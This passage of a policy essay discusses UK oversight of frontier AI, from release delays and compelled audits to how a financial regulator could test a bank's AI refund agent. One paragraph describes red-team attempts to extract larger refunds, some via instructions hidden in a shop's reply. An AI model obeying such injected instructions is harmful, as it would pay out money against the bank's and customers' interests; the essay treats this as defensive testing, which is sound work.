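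A company can respond to such conditions by releasing its models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the US or never, compared with 11% for the EU. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so something else, such as data protection law or commercial priorities, must explain at least part of the 7%. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases a stricter law might delay or prevent, though a rough one because the two markets differ in other ways too.

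Auditors need the power to compel disclosure, because a company that has broken its own safety rules has the strongest reason to withhold the records that would show it. Ability tests can rely mostly on voluntary cooperation, as long as the testers say publicly when a developer refuses. AISI could therefore keep its agreements with developers while a separate regulator held the power to compel disclosure and used it only where cooperation failed. Developers might then be more guarded with AISI, but banks talk to supervisors who can fine them, partly because they would otherwise face a formal demand.

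### What a sector regulator can test for itself

A financial regulator can examine how a bank uses a frontier model without waiting for any of this. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's research paper *Frontier and agentic AI* argues that the central question is whether a model's abilities could materially affect critical financial services. For AI agents, the answer depends on the model, what the bank lets the agents access, and how well the bank's controls work. The bank holds the evidence about access and controls, and its supervisor can demand it.

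Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to handle disputed card payments and lets it refund up to £500 without human approval. The FCA could have a shared team test a copy of the system filled with invented customers. The team might make 300 attempts to get a larger refund, some of them through instructions hidden in a shop's reply to the bank. Even if none of the attempts worked, their true success rate could still be about 1%.

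The bank can do better by putting the limit in its ordinary payment software, which would block any refund above £500 regardless of the model's output. The team could then check the limit directly by reading the code. This way, a regulator can be surer of a bank's controls than AISI can be of the model itself, without needing anything from the developer.

The team should also have the bank switch the agent off while 200 disputes are open. Staff would have to work out which refunds had already gone out, finish the remaining cases and correct any duplicates. The Dubai paper treats unfinished work and recovery after a disruption as part of a firm's resilience. Banks outside the United States have a particular reason to practise this. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A British bank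 that relies on one American model should know how long it could operate without that model.

The same test would work at other banks with small changes, so regulators could easily share this work. The test would not reveal why the model failed, whether the developer already knew, or whether a hidden weakness affected every bank that used it. The financial regulators would need information from the developer to answer those questions. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party to the financial sector, which lets the Bank of England and the FCA demand information from it and set rules for its resilience. Those powers concern the services the company provides to financial firms, so they would not let the Bank inspect how a developer trains its next model.
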